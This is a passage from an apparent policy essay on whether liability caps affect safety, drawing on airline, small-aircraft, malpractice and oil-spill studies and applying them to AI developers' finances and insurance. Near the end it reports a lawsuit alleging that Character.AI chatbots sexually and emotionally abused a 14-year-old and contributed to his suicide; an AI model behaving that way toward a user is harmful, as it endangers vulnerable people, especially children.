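When senators were reconsidering the unbreakable cap in 1990, Mead told them that litigation had not affected airline safety. He relied on RAND's researchers, who had concluded that lawsuits gave airlines no financial reason to change their safety practices. Insurers paid the damages, and a study for the International Chamber of Commerce had put the cost of liability insurance at about 0.2% of airlines' operating revenue over ten years. Mead thought changing the liability limit would alter premiums too little to affect safety. He thought airlines were careful because crashes drove customers away and because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, could fine them, seize their aircraft or revoke their operating certificates.

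The 0.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from a study of the Warsaw system, in which caps held down claims on international flights. The premium may have been low partly because of the cap. According to AeroSafety World (2007), a 2006 survey of 51 large airlines found a higher figure, with insurance premiums at about 1.5% of revenue, though this presumably includes cover for the aircraft themselves.

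More basically, an average premium doesn't show how much an airline saves by being more careful. Suppose an airline with $5 billion in revenue pays 0.2% of it, or $10 million, for liability insurance. A better maintenance programme would cost $500,000 a year and cut the risk of a crash by a tenth. If the insurer checks maintenance and matches the premium to the risk, the premium falls by $1 million, twice the cost of the programme. If the insurer charges every airline the same rate, the premium stays at $10 million and the airline saves nothing.

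A low premium can be a sign that liability is working. In the earlier example, a fully liable developer expected to pay only $50 million in damages because it had spent $150 million on care. Someone who looked only at the $50 million could miss liability's effect on that spending.

The useful evidence is therefore how closely each airline's premiums follow its own conduct. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) says that premiums usually depend on the whole industry's record. Premiums can also change for reasons no single airline controls. *They've Got You Covered* (AeroSafety World, 2013) puts premiums just after the September 2001 attacks at eight to ten times their 2013 level, and attributes the later fall mostly to plentiful capital and competition among insurers.

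An airline's premiums do rise somewhat after its own crashes. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reports an estimate by Mitchell and Maloney (1989) that an airline at fault for a crash paid extra liability premiums over the next five years totaling about 90% of one year's premium. For the airline in the example, that would be $9 million. If the crash killed 200 passengers and each family received $490,000, the average that Mead gives for claims under American domestic law, the damages would be $98 million. The airline would repay less than a tenth of this through higher premiums, and the insurer would have to recover the rest from all its customers.

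This kind of insurance weakens liability much as a cap does, because the airline chooses how careful to be as if it could lose $9 million instead of $98 million. Removing a treaty cap would then make airlines more careful only if insurers made the airline at fault pay for more of the larger claims. This supports Mead's conclusion better than the average premium does, but it doesn't prove it, because an insurer may also demand safety improvements before selling a policy, and premiums wouldn't show that.

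### What lawsuits reveal

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader took the opposite view in *Liability Without Limit*, after the Senate voted against the protocols in 1983. He argued that the "uncertain prospect of unbudgeted for costs" deters carelessness, and that airlines might make less effort if they could cap their liability and have passengers pay for crashes in advance.

His own figures weaken this argument. He says airlines insured themselves for $400 million to $500 million per accident, for less than 30 cents per passenger trip. An airline with that much cover has already budgeted for the damages from almost any crash. He also describes the existing system as unlimited liability, but the $75,000 cap still applied to international flights to and from the United States. Any deterrence above that amount came mainly from the risk of wilful-misconduct verdicts, which were very rare.

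Nader's other argument is about information, so it can hold even if insurers pay all the damages. He writes that over 35 years, lawyers for crash victims obtained internal documents and testimony about airlines' safety failings, and publicised this evidence or gave it to regulators. Mead answered that government investigators find most of these facts anyway and publish them, whereas settlements sometimes keep evidence secret. Neither claim is easy to check, because Nader gives no example in his column of a failing that a lawsuit uncovered and investigators missed, and Mead doesn't say how often settlements sealed the records.

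Even if Nader was right, a cap alone would not stop lawsuits from producing this information, because families look for evidence of fault when fault affects how much they receive. Fault would not have affected the amount under the protocols, just as it would not under strict liability for the full harm. The Montreal Convention keeps fault relevant in claims above its threshold.

### What a crash costs an airline

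A low cap does less harm if passengers reliably abandon airlines that crash.

Mitchell and Maloney tested this with share prices, as did *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988). Both studies compared the change in an airline's share price just after a fatal crash with the change expected from the wider market's movement. The table gives their results as Rose summarises them.

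| | Mitchell and Maloney | Borenstein and Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 34 pilot-error crashes, 1964–87 | 62 with passengers aboard, 1962–85 |
| Fall in share value on the first day | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall over two days | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Average loss in 1990 dollars | $22 million to $31 million | $12 million |

Mitchell and Maloney attributed about $10 million of the loss to higher insurance premiums and most of the rest to an expected loss of customers. They studied 22 crashes for which the airline was not at fault and concluded that investors did not punish airlines for those. Rose is more cautious, because share prices fell about half as much after those crashes as after crashes that were the airline's fault, and the difference could be due to chance.

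Borenstein and Zimmerman also found that airlines lost virtually no passengers after a crash from 1960 to 1977, when the government still controlled fares and routes. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, they estimated a loss over four months equal to 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, but the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. They describe the fall in share value as quite small compared with the total cost of a crash to society. The loss of customers therefore seems to have been a poor substitute for liability, at least in the United States, for most of the period in which the low cap was in dispute.

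Some evidence points to larger penalties. According to Mead, Pan American's chairman called the Lockerbie bombing the main cause of a $248 million increase in the company's operating loss in 1989. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999, in which airlines lost about 22% of their monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash. Demand for other airlines also temporarily fell by 5%, so careful airlines lost business when a crash damaged the industry's reputation.

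Airlines' incentives are hard to infer from these reactions. Passengers already know that aircraft sometimes crash, so one more accident may not change their opinion of an airline. As Rose points out, a weak reaction could mean that customers pay little attention to safety. It could also mean that airlines never let standards slip because they know customers would punish them severely. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in share prices after accidents but concluded that these did not directly motivate airlines to improve safety. They attributed the movements to investors treating airline shares as short-term investments.

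The strongest market reaction that Rose describes also involved a regulator. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its share value in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the FAA did not ground the fleet and the company's shares hardly moved. In the first two weeks after the Sioux City crash, about a third of passengers who would have booked a DC-10 avoided it, but most of that effect disappeared within eight weeks.

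### Profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) asked whether airlines under financial pressure become less safe. She had no adequate data on safety spending, so she studied accidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. For each airline, she compared the accident rate with the previous year's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue). She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

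A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The relationship also appeared when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it probably isn't just that good managers are better at both making money and preventing accidents. It was strongest at smaller airlines, and there was no clear relationship at the largest ones.

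This suggests that regulation left at least the smaller airlines some freedom over how safe to be, without which liability could not affect their safety. It also raises the possibility that extra liability could make airlines less safe by reducing their profits. The European Commission estimated that removing the cap would add insurance costs of at most 0.35% of operating costs. If all of that came out of profit, Rose's results would imply only about 0.3% more accidents.

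Financial trouble can also make liability a weaker deterrent. Savage explains that an airline near bankruptcy can save money now by spending less on prevention, then use bankruptcy to avoid paying for later crashes. This is another case of the judgment-proof problem, which raising or removing a legal cap would not solve.

### Lawsuits and later injuries

Funari's 2011 doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, directly tested whether lawsuits are associated with better safety. Funari used quarterly data on 98 American airlines from 1990 to mid-2006 to estimate how an airline's accidents and injuries changed with the federal passenger lawsuits and FAA fines it had faced over the previous four quarters.

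Ten more lawsuits in a quarter were associated with between 0.5 and 1 fewer injuries later, compared with an average of about 1.4 injuries per airline per quarter. Lawsuits were not associated with fewer accidents or incidents (hazardous events that fall short of an accident). FAA fines were not associated with a reduction in any of the three.

The flights were all within the United States, where the treaty cap did not apply, so the study can't show what a cap does. At most, it suggests that liability matters.

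Even that is uncertain, because the result could arise without any improvement in safety. Suppose an airline has one crash in twenty quarters, which injures 100 people, and they all sue in the following quarter. The airline averages five injuries a quarter. In the quarter after the lawsuits it has none, five below its average, although it is no safer than before. Funari's main estimates compare each airline with its own average, so rare and severe crashes can make lawsuits appear to reduce injuries.

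A crash can also lead to improvements unrelated to litigation. Investigators make recommendations, regulators inspect the airline, and managers may be shocked into changing their practices. Funari also notes that half the airlines left the sample before the sample period ended, most of them through bankruptcy, and that state courts did not keep consistent records of lawsuits.

The result for FAA fines needs similar caution because the agency tends to fine airlines it already considers unsafe, which could hide a deterrent effect. The fines were also small, averaging about $25,000, with more than half below $10,000. Funari's results therefore provide little evidence about the FAA's stronger powers, such as taking away an airline's operating certificate. Six airlines in the sample stopped flying for that reason.

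In 1990 the GAO cited the threat of FAA penalties as a reason why safety did not depend on lawsuits. It criticised the FAA in reports in 1998, 2004 and 2005 for repeatedly reducing fines.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Airlines became much safer during the dispute over the cap, for many reasons other than the cap. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, Savage (1999) calculates that accidents per departure at large American airlines fell by 5.6% a year in the 1960s and 8.2% a year in the 1970s. He links the 1960s improvement to jet aircraft and better air traffic control. Airlines serving the United States accepted the $75,000 limit in 1966, in the middle of this improvement, so simply comparing accident rates before and after 1966 would mistake the effect of safer aircraft for an effect of the higher limit.

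Economists can disagree even about the effects of rules aimed directly at safety. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft on short routes, and the airlines' passenger fatality rate then fell by more than half. Rose thinks the new rules had a dramatic effect. Savage attributes most of the fall to the larger turboprop aircraft that commuter airlines were buying as traffic grew. A change in liability works only through airlines' finances, so its effect would be even harder to separate from other causes.

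Another difficulty is that many airlines used the same aircraft, crews and mechanics on capped and uncapped routes. Savage argues that airlines set one level of safety for their whole network, since maintaining an aircraft to one standard for Chicago and another for London would be impractical. A comparison of capped and uncapped routes would therefore find no difference even if liability strongly affected the airline's overall safety.

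The effect of the cap should depend on how much of an airline's business it covered. A large American airline with mostly domestic passengers faced liability for the full harm on most of its flights, so a cap on its international flights would have changed its incentives very little. An airline from a small country, which carried almost all its passengers on international flights, had much more to gain.

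### A study that could test the cap

The removal of caps in the 1990s offers a better test, because airlines lost them at different times. Japanese airlines lost theirs in 1992, others when they joined the international waiver, and any remaining EU airlines by law in 1998. Researchers could measure how each airline's safety record changed after it lost the cap and compare this with the change over the same years at airlines that still had one. Improvements in aircraft that reached both groups equally would cancel out. If liability matters, safety should have improved most at airlines that had carried a large share of their passengers under the cap.

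Accidents are probably too rare to use in testing whether liability limits affected safety. Rose gives rates of about three accidents and 87 incidents per million departures for large American airlines in the early 1980s. At those rates, ten million departures would produce about 30 accidents and 870 incidents. A 10% improvement in safety would prevent three accidents, but chance alone could easily change the number by five or six. The same improvement would prevent 87 incidents, well above the chance variation of about 30.

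However, airlines report many of their own incidents, and the most careful airlines may report more. Researchers would also want to examine spending on training and maintenance, and technical records. Moses and Savage mention records of engine shutdowns in flight, which no one had analysed as of 1990.

The Japanese airlines and those that joined the waiver chose to give up the cap, and safer or richer airlines may have done so first. The European law avoids part of this problem because it was compulsory, but some European airlines had already given up the cap voluntarily. The European Union also finished opening its airline market to competition in 1997, which could have affected safety by changing airlines' profits.

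Researchers should also check whether each airline's premiums depended more on its own safety record after the cap ended. If they did not, a finding of no effect on safety might mean only that insurance had shielded airlines from the change. It would be weak evidence of what happens when a firm has to bear more of the damages itself.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The argument that liability adds little to airline safety depends on other pressures that are weaker or absent for AI. Most people who die in air crashes are the airline's customers, which gives other customers a reason to avoid that airline, but many victims of an AI catastrophe might never have used the model. If passengers return to an airline within a few months of a crash, businesses may be even less likely to give up a useful model after it harms strangers.

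Aviation also has official investigators, who examine wreckage and flight recorders and publish what they find. Mead cites their work in answer to Nader's claim that lawsuits are needed to uncover safety failings. AI has no comparable body to routinely investigate serious accidents, and state laws on incident reporting rely largely on developers' own accounts. Lawsuits could therefore reveal much more about AI developers than they did about airlines, if the liability rule still gives victims a reason to investigate fault or courts order developers to disclose their records.

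The third pressure that AI developers lack is a licensing regulator. An American airline can't carry passengers without a certificate, which the FAA can revoke. An AI developer needs no comparable licence to release a model in the United States. Mead's conclusion that airlines would stay careful without litigation over fault relied partly on the FAA's power to revoke certificates, so it gives little support to capping AI developers' liability.

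The industries are alike in other ways. Customers can't easily judge how safe the product is. Savage argues that passengers may recognise a notoriously dangerous airline but can't rank the ordinary ones by safety. A business choosing between two AI models has a similar problem. Catastrophes in both industries are also so rare that insurers have little experience on which to base a premium, and one company's accident can damage its competitors' reputations.

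Just as an airline maintains one fleet for many routes, an AI developer usually trains one model for users in many places, so much of its safety work applies to all of them. If one American state capped liability and the others did not, the developer would probably base its safety spending on what it could lose across the whole country. A small state's cap might therefore have little effect on how safe the model was, although the developer could still add safeguards in some states or withhold the model there. Similarly, unlimited liability in a large state could make the model safer for people in states with caps.

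## What limits on liability did in other industries

Nobody has isolated the airline cap's effect on safety, but in other industries lawmakers have changed liability for some firms or places and not for others. Economists call this a natural experiment, because they can compare the two groups almost as if the groups had been randomly assigned. The closest examples come from small aircraft, American medicine and oil drilling.

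### Small aircraft

In the early 1990s, American makers of small private aircraft faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against a manufacturer once the aircraft was 18 years old. The act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying scheduled passenger services. A new part starts its own 18-year period. A manufacturer that knowingly hid safety information from the FAA loses the protection if the hidden problem caused the harm.

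*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) found that accidents involving these aircraft fell after the law limited manufacturers' liability. If fear of lawsuits were the main thing keeping the aircraft safe, accidents should have risen.

The method relies on when each aircraft turns 18. The manufacturer designed and built it long before then, and can do little to change it on that date. Aircraft of the same model also reach that age in different years. If accidents drop when aircraft pass 18, and do so only after the law took effect, the most likely reason is that their owners or pilots behaved differently.

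The two economists matched registration records with accident reports for 1982 to 2003 and analysed a sample of 20,000 aircraft. In a typical year, about 0.74% of aircraft had an accident. Losing the right to sue the manufacturer reduced that to about 0.66%, a fall of 11%. Among aircraft that turned 18 after 1994, the fall was about 12%. The economists also repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 and found no effect, which suggests that 18-year-old aircraft were not becoming safer for some other reason. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives a larger fall of 13.6% for the version they published in 2012.

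They attribute the fall to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Suppose a night flight has a one-in-10,000 chance of a crash that would cost the owner $3 million, an expected loss of $300. If the owner could recover two-thirds of any loss by suing the manufacturer, the expected loss would drop to $100. An owner who valued the flight at $200 would then fly, but would stay home without the right to sue.

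Owners seemed to become more cautious. They retired old aircraft sooner, and the share of their flying done at night fell by about two-thirds, although the flying data covered only two years after the law. Other precautions were recorded only for aircraft that had crashed, and those records could mislead because careful owners crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore focused on crashes that officials blamed entirely on the weather. Among those aircraft, recent inspections became 14.5% more common after the change, and crews were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

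The evidence has weaknesses. The simplest comparison, between aircraft aged 17 and 19, showed a 15% fall that could have been due to chance. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell, and by almost 100%, which the paper itself described as too much. In the published version, serious accidents that did not involve mechanical failure fell too. The overall decline is therefore more believable than any breakdown by type of accident.

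The study also can't show how liability affects the design of new aircraft, because it deliberately compares aircraft whose designs were already fixed. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) reports that lawsuits had led engineers to pay more attention to how parts fail and whether people could survive a crash. But Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability made flying more dangerous by making new aircraft expensive, so owners kept flying older ones. They estimate that this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. They attribute a 90% collapse in sales of new aircraft to liability, so their estimate would be lower if other causes contributed.

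The fall in accidents after 1994 depended on people who had lost their claims and could reduce the risk themselves. Pilots can cancel a flight or book an inspection, which householders under the flight path can't do. The 1994 law doesn't apply to anyone who was outside the aircraft, so householders kept their claims. Helland and Tabarrok caution against generalising to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and owners have plenty of safety information.

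### Medical malpractice

Patients have much less control over their safety than pilots do. American states have capped malpractice damages at different times, and some courts have struck the caps down, so researchers can compare states before and after each change. Most of these caps limit only non-economic damages, which are mainly for pain and suffering.

Currie and MacLeod used birth records from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their liability laws for *First Do No Harm?*, a 2006 working paper published in 2008. Caps on non-economic damages increased preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by 6% and caesarean sections by about 5%. Complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position, didn't change, which makes it more likely that the caps affected doctors' care. The newborns' health scores didn't change either.

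A different reform had the opposite effect. Under joint and several liability, a hospital may have to pay for a doctor's mistake, and a doctor for a nurse's. Some states limited this rule to defendants who were at least half to blame. Preventable complications then fell by 13%. Currie and MacLeod suggest that doctors became more careful because they now paid for more of their own mistakes and fewer of other people's. This finding held up well when they changed their method, while the result for caps depended on accounting for the other reforms.

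The reform is relevant to AI because the Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers that contributed to the same model jointly and severally liable. The births study suggests that this could weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, unless a developer that pays more than its share can reliably recover the excess from the others. But without joint liability, victims get less if the developer most at fault is bankrupt.

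Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, looked at hospital patients more generally and found more preventable injuries after states adopted caps. Nora Freeman Engstrom described an earlier version in a 2015 review for Jotwell, an online law journal. That version compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states without caps in that period, and found a 10% to 15% increase across a broad range of injuries. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not noticeably rise. The study relied on hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that something else may have changed in the five states.

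In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2015) found that caps on malpractice damages made little difference to deaths in hospital, avoidable admissions, injuries to mothers or cancer screening. Their estimates for several of these measures were precise enough to rule out a large effect.

They found much larger effects when states changed the standard of care. American courts used to judge doctors by what other local doctors did, and about 16 states switched to a national standard during the period. Where care had been worse than average, the switch raised the legal standard. Preventable complications of childbirth then fell by about 40% and deaths in hospital from selected conditions by about 7%. Doctors mostly didn't become less careful in states where the switch lowered the standard because care had been better than average. These estimates rest on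 a small number of states, so their exact size is uncertain, but the improvements began only after the law changed.

This fits the accident model, in which a cap has little effect under a negligence rule unless it is quite low. Frakes and Jena compare changing the standard to changing a speed limit, and capping damages to reducing the fine.

### Why the malpractice findings differ

The studies contradict one another less than they seem to. For preventable complications of childbirth, Frakes and Jena's fullest estimate is compatible with an increase of up to 5.7% after a cap, close to the 6% that Currie and MacLeod found. Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Deaths are heavily influenced by how ill patients were, so a modest decline in care could cause many more infections or falls without visibly changing the death rate.

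Caps may also have changed doctors' incentives very little. Insurers pay almost all malpractice damages, and they usually set premiums by specialty and area, not by a doctor's own record. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients make a claim, according to Jotwell. Doctors can't insure against the time, stress and damage to their reputation that a lawsuit brings. A cap therefore affects the care they give mainly by discouraging people from suing.

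Researchers disagree about the effects of caps on medical malpractice damages. Donohue and Ho, in *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims*, found no evidence that caps adopted between 1991 and 2004 changed the number of claims. Sharkey (2005) found that caps on non-economic damages had no significant effect on total compensation in verdicts from 22 states. This may be because lawyers and juries put more of the award into categories the caps don't cover, such as lost earnings.

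Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and concluded that caps on non-economic damages generally reduce claims and don't harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, funded the review, but the review also reports unfavourable studies, including one that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that a study may find no effect only because its estimates are too imprecise, and that few of the studies they reviewed use newer methods for comparing states that changed their laws at different times.

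In a more extreme case from the review, active-duty members of the US armed forces treated on a military base cannot sue for malpractice. Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care but found no evidence that it harmed mothers or babies. Professional ethics and military discipline may have kept doctors careful. A software company deciding how long to test a model faces much less of either pressure.

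### Oil spills

Most victims of an oil spill have no relationship with the company that caused it. Fishermen and hotel owners can't inspect an offshore well, and their businesses depend on the coast. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The act makes the operator of a ship or an offshore well strictly liable for a spill. The operator of an offshore well owes the whole cost of the clean-up, plus damages up to a cap, including lost income and harm to wildlife and beaches. The cap was $75 million in 2010, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $168 million by 2023.

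The cap doesn't apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, even if a contractor was responsible. An operator also loses the cap by failing to report the spill or to cooperate with the clean-up. States can impose further, uncapped liability under their own laws.

The cap on liability for spills is far easier to break than the airlines' cap was. Crash victims had to prove wilful misconduct, which they rarely managed, while spill victims need only prove that a broken safety rule caused the spill. The cap works somewhat like a safe harbour, because an operator that follows the rules limits what it can lose. But unlike a full safe harbour, it leaves victims with some compensation even when the operator broke no rules. A similar cap for AI developers would depend on detailed safety rules, and the United States has few for AI.

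In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP said it would not rely on the $75 million cap on its liability for damages, and under pressure from the White House it set up a $20 billion fund for claims. It would have lost the cap anyway, because a federal judge found it grossly negligent in 2014. In 2015 BP agreed to pay federal, state and local governments up to $20.8 billion, and by 2018 it put its total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up and penalties, which the cap never covered. But BP paid individuals and businesses alone more than $10 billion, over 130 times the cap.

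The Deepwater Horizon disaster is weak evidence on whether the cap had made BP careless. Any spill that large was likely to involve a broken rule, which would remove the cap, so BP could not have counted on it. BP took serious risks although it was exposed to losses of tens of billions of dollars, much as TEPCO did under Japan's unlimited nuclear liability. We can't tell from one disaster how many others the same exposure prevented. Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the Oil Pollution Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, so the drop can't be attributed to liability alone.

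BP survived the Deepwater Horizon spill because it was one of the largest companies in the world. If a company with $500 million in assets had drilled the same well, it would have gone bankrupt and left almost all the damage unpaid. The Oil Pollution Act requires offshore operators to show that they can pay for a spill, but only up to $150 million. After the spill, some senators tried to raise the act's liability cap to $10 billion. Opponents said that only the largest oil companies could then drill offshore, and the bill failed.

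The best evidence on small operators comes from onshore oil and gas wells. In 2001, Texas began requiring companies to post bonds, which the state could use to plug abandoned wells if the company failed. A company with ten wells or fewer had to post $25,000, and one with 100 or more, $250,000. A small company could no longer avoid all of the plugging costs by going bankrupt, and bond sellers had a reason to refuse risky customers.

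*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Judson Boomhower, 2019) found that small companies produced less oil and gas after the rule and that their environmental record improved substantially. Some left the industry, and most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. The law on who was liable for pollution hadn't changed, but small companies could no longer avoid paying, so this is unusually direct evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care. However, the harm was mostly leaks and abandoned wells, which are far more common and less destructive than a blowout at sea.

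Large companies may also move dangerous work into small ones to escape liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to carcinogens, and found that small companies had multiplied in the more hazardous ones. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Small companies may have done well in those industries for other reasons, but the findings suggest that raising or removing a cap could encourage firms to put their riskiest work in subsidiaries with few assets, unless the law also makes the parent company liable or requires insurance.

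### Which case is closest to AI

| Case | Full liability | Capped liability | No liability, or none a firm could pay | Could victims protect themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers paid more attention to crash safety, but owners took less care | Not tested | Accidents fell by 11% to 14% when claims against makers ended | Often, because many owned or flew the aircraft |
| Medical malpractice | Insurers paid nearly all damages, so careless doctors lost little money | Results range from no clear effect to 10% to 15% more preventable injuries | No detected harm to mothers or babies in military care | Hardly |
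| Oil spills | BP paid about $65 billion, but the prospect had not made it careful enough | The $75 million cap did not limit what BP paid | Small Texas companies polluted less once they had to post bonds | No |

Oil spills are the closest case to an AI accident that harms third parties. In both, the victims can do little to protect themselves, and the damage can exceed everything the company owns. Both industries also include very large companies and firms with few assets. The Texas study therefore deserves more weight than the others in judging what AI developers would do if they couldn't pay for the harm they risked. It supports making developers prove that they can pay, whether or not their liability is capped. It doesn't show whether a cap would make a rich developer less careful, because no researcher has compared large oil companies with and without one.

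The comparison with oil drilling probably makes liability look more effective than it would be for AI. Investigators can usually trace oil to a particular well, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. This weakens the developer's incentive to be careful.

Malpractice comes second. Most patients can't judge their treatment or make it safer, but they do choose to see a doctor, and the harm is rarely too large for an insurer to pay. The studies that found more injuries after caps are a reason to worry about caps for AI developers, since doctors have stronger professional reasons to be careful than most companies do. The studies that found no effect are less reassuring, because they cover doctors whose insurers would have paid the damages anyway. An AI developer that pays its own damages, or whose premiums depend on its own safety record, would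 save far more from a cap than a doctor does.

The small-aircraft result is the least relevant to third parties, but it may apply to businesses that use AI. A company that deploys an agent decides which systems the agent can reach and whether a person checks its work, much as a pilot decides whether to fly at night. If the developer had to compensate the company for every loss, the company would have less reason to make these decisions carefully. Congress dealt with the same problem in 1994 by limiting the claims of people aboard the aircraft but not those of people on the ground. A law on AI could similarly limit what developers owe their business customers but not what they owe strangers.

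## Whether AI developers could pay, and whether insurers would make them safer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had $131 billion on hand when it applied to list its shares in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Character.AI, a chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy the same month, put its assets at no more than $100 million. Under unlimited liability, Anthropic could pay for the $100 billion accident in the earlier examples, but Character.AI could pay for at most a thousandth of it.

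### What the largest developers could pay

Anthropic's listing in November raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Some of the money went to existing shareholders, who were selling stock in the offering, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its listing in June. Semafor reported that OpenAI had raised $60 billion by about October 2025.

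Developers have far less insurance than cash. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. The table shows how much of various losses each sum would pay for. It again counts each death as a $10 million loss, although courts often award less.

| Harm | A company with $100 million | OpenAI's reported insurance, $300 million | Anthropic's $131 billion |
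|---|---|---|---|
| One death, $10 million | All | All | All |
| A hundred deaths, $1 billion | 10% | 30% | All |
| The accident in the earlier examples, $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | All, if no other creditor claims the money |
| The coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States, $16 trillion | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | 0.8% |

By October 2026 Anthropic had enough to cover a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman had doubted any AI firm could do alone. About a year earlier, the company had raised only $32 billion in total.

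The owners stand to lose the value of the whole company, not just its cash. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused a $100 billion accident, its owners could bear the full harm. So in the accident model they would spend $150 million on care, the best level. A cap of $16 billion, the size of the American nuclear industry's, would cut their spending to $58 million. For the richest developers, a legal cap could now weaken the incentive to take care far more than limited assets do.

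For the largest catastrophes, however, the owners would spend too little on care. If the accident would do $16 trillion of harm, the best amount to spend in the same model is $404 million. The owners could lose at most $1.5 trillion, so they would spend $285 million, leaving the risk about eleven times as high as it would be with the best amount of spending.

How much victims could collect is less certain. A share price reflects expected profits, which might disappear after a catastrophe, especially if governments stopped the company from selling its models. The company would then struggle to raise the money it needed by selling shares. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

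Those commitments could greatly reduce what victims receive in a bankruptcy. Suppose a developer has $130 billion, owes victims $100 billion and goes bankrupt because its customers have left. Its computing suppliers then claim $300 billion for broken contracts. If victims and suppliers rank equally, as they usually would, they share the $130 billion in proportion to their claims, which total $400 billion, and the victims receive about $32 billion. A legislature could avoid this by ranking victims first, or by making developers set money aside for them in advance.

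### What Anthropic told investors

American companies must describe their main risks to investors before they list their shares. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledged that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that a severe incident could expose it to liability, and that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

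Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. Its past losses are more informative. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its alleged use of pirated books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Anthropic's lawyers had told the court that the damages could be "business-threatening", as quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*.

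Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. CSIS explains that developers commonly indemnify business customers against intellectual property suits by third parties, but limit most of their other obligations to those customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under those terms, a hospital that paid $2 million a year for a model and lost $50 million through the model's mistakes could recover at most $2 million. The terms would not bind the hospital's patients, who could still sue for their full losses if they showed that OpenAI was liable to them.

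### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create and talk to chatbots with distinct personalities, and many of them were children. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued the company in the *Garcia* case. She accused it of sexually and emotionally abusing her son through its chatbots, and said the abuse led to his suicide. Harrison Dupré's *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (2026) reports that several more families sued and that the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount.

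The lawsuits may have made Character.AI safer. In 2025, about a year after the first one, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) describes mounting pressure from parents and lawmakers as well, so liability may not have been the deciding factor.

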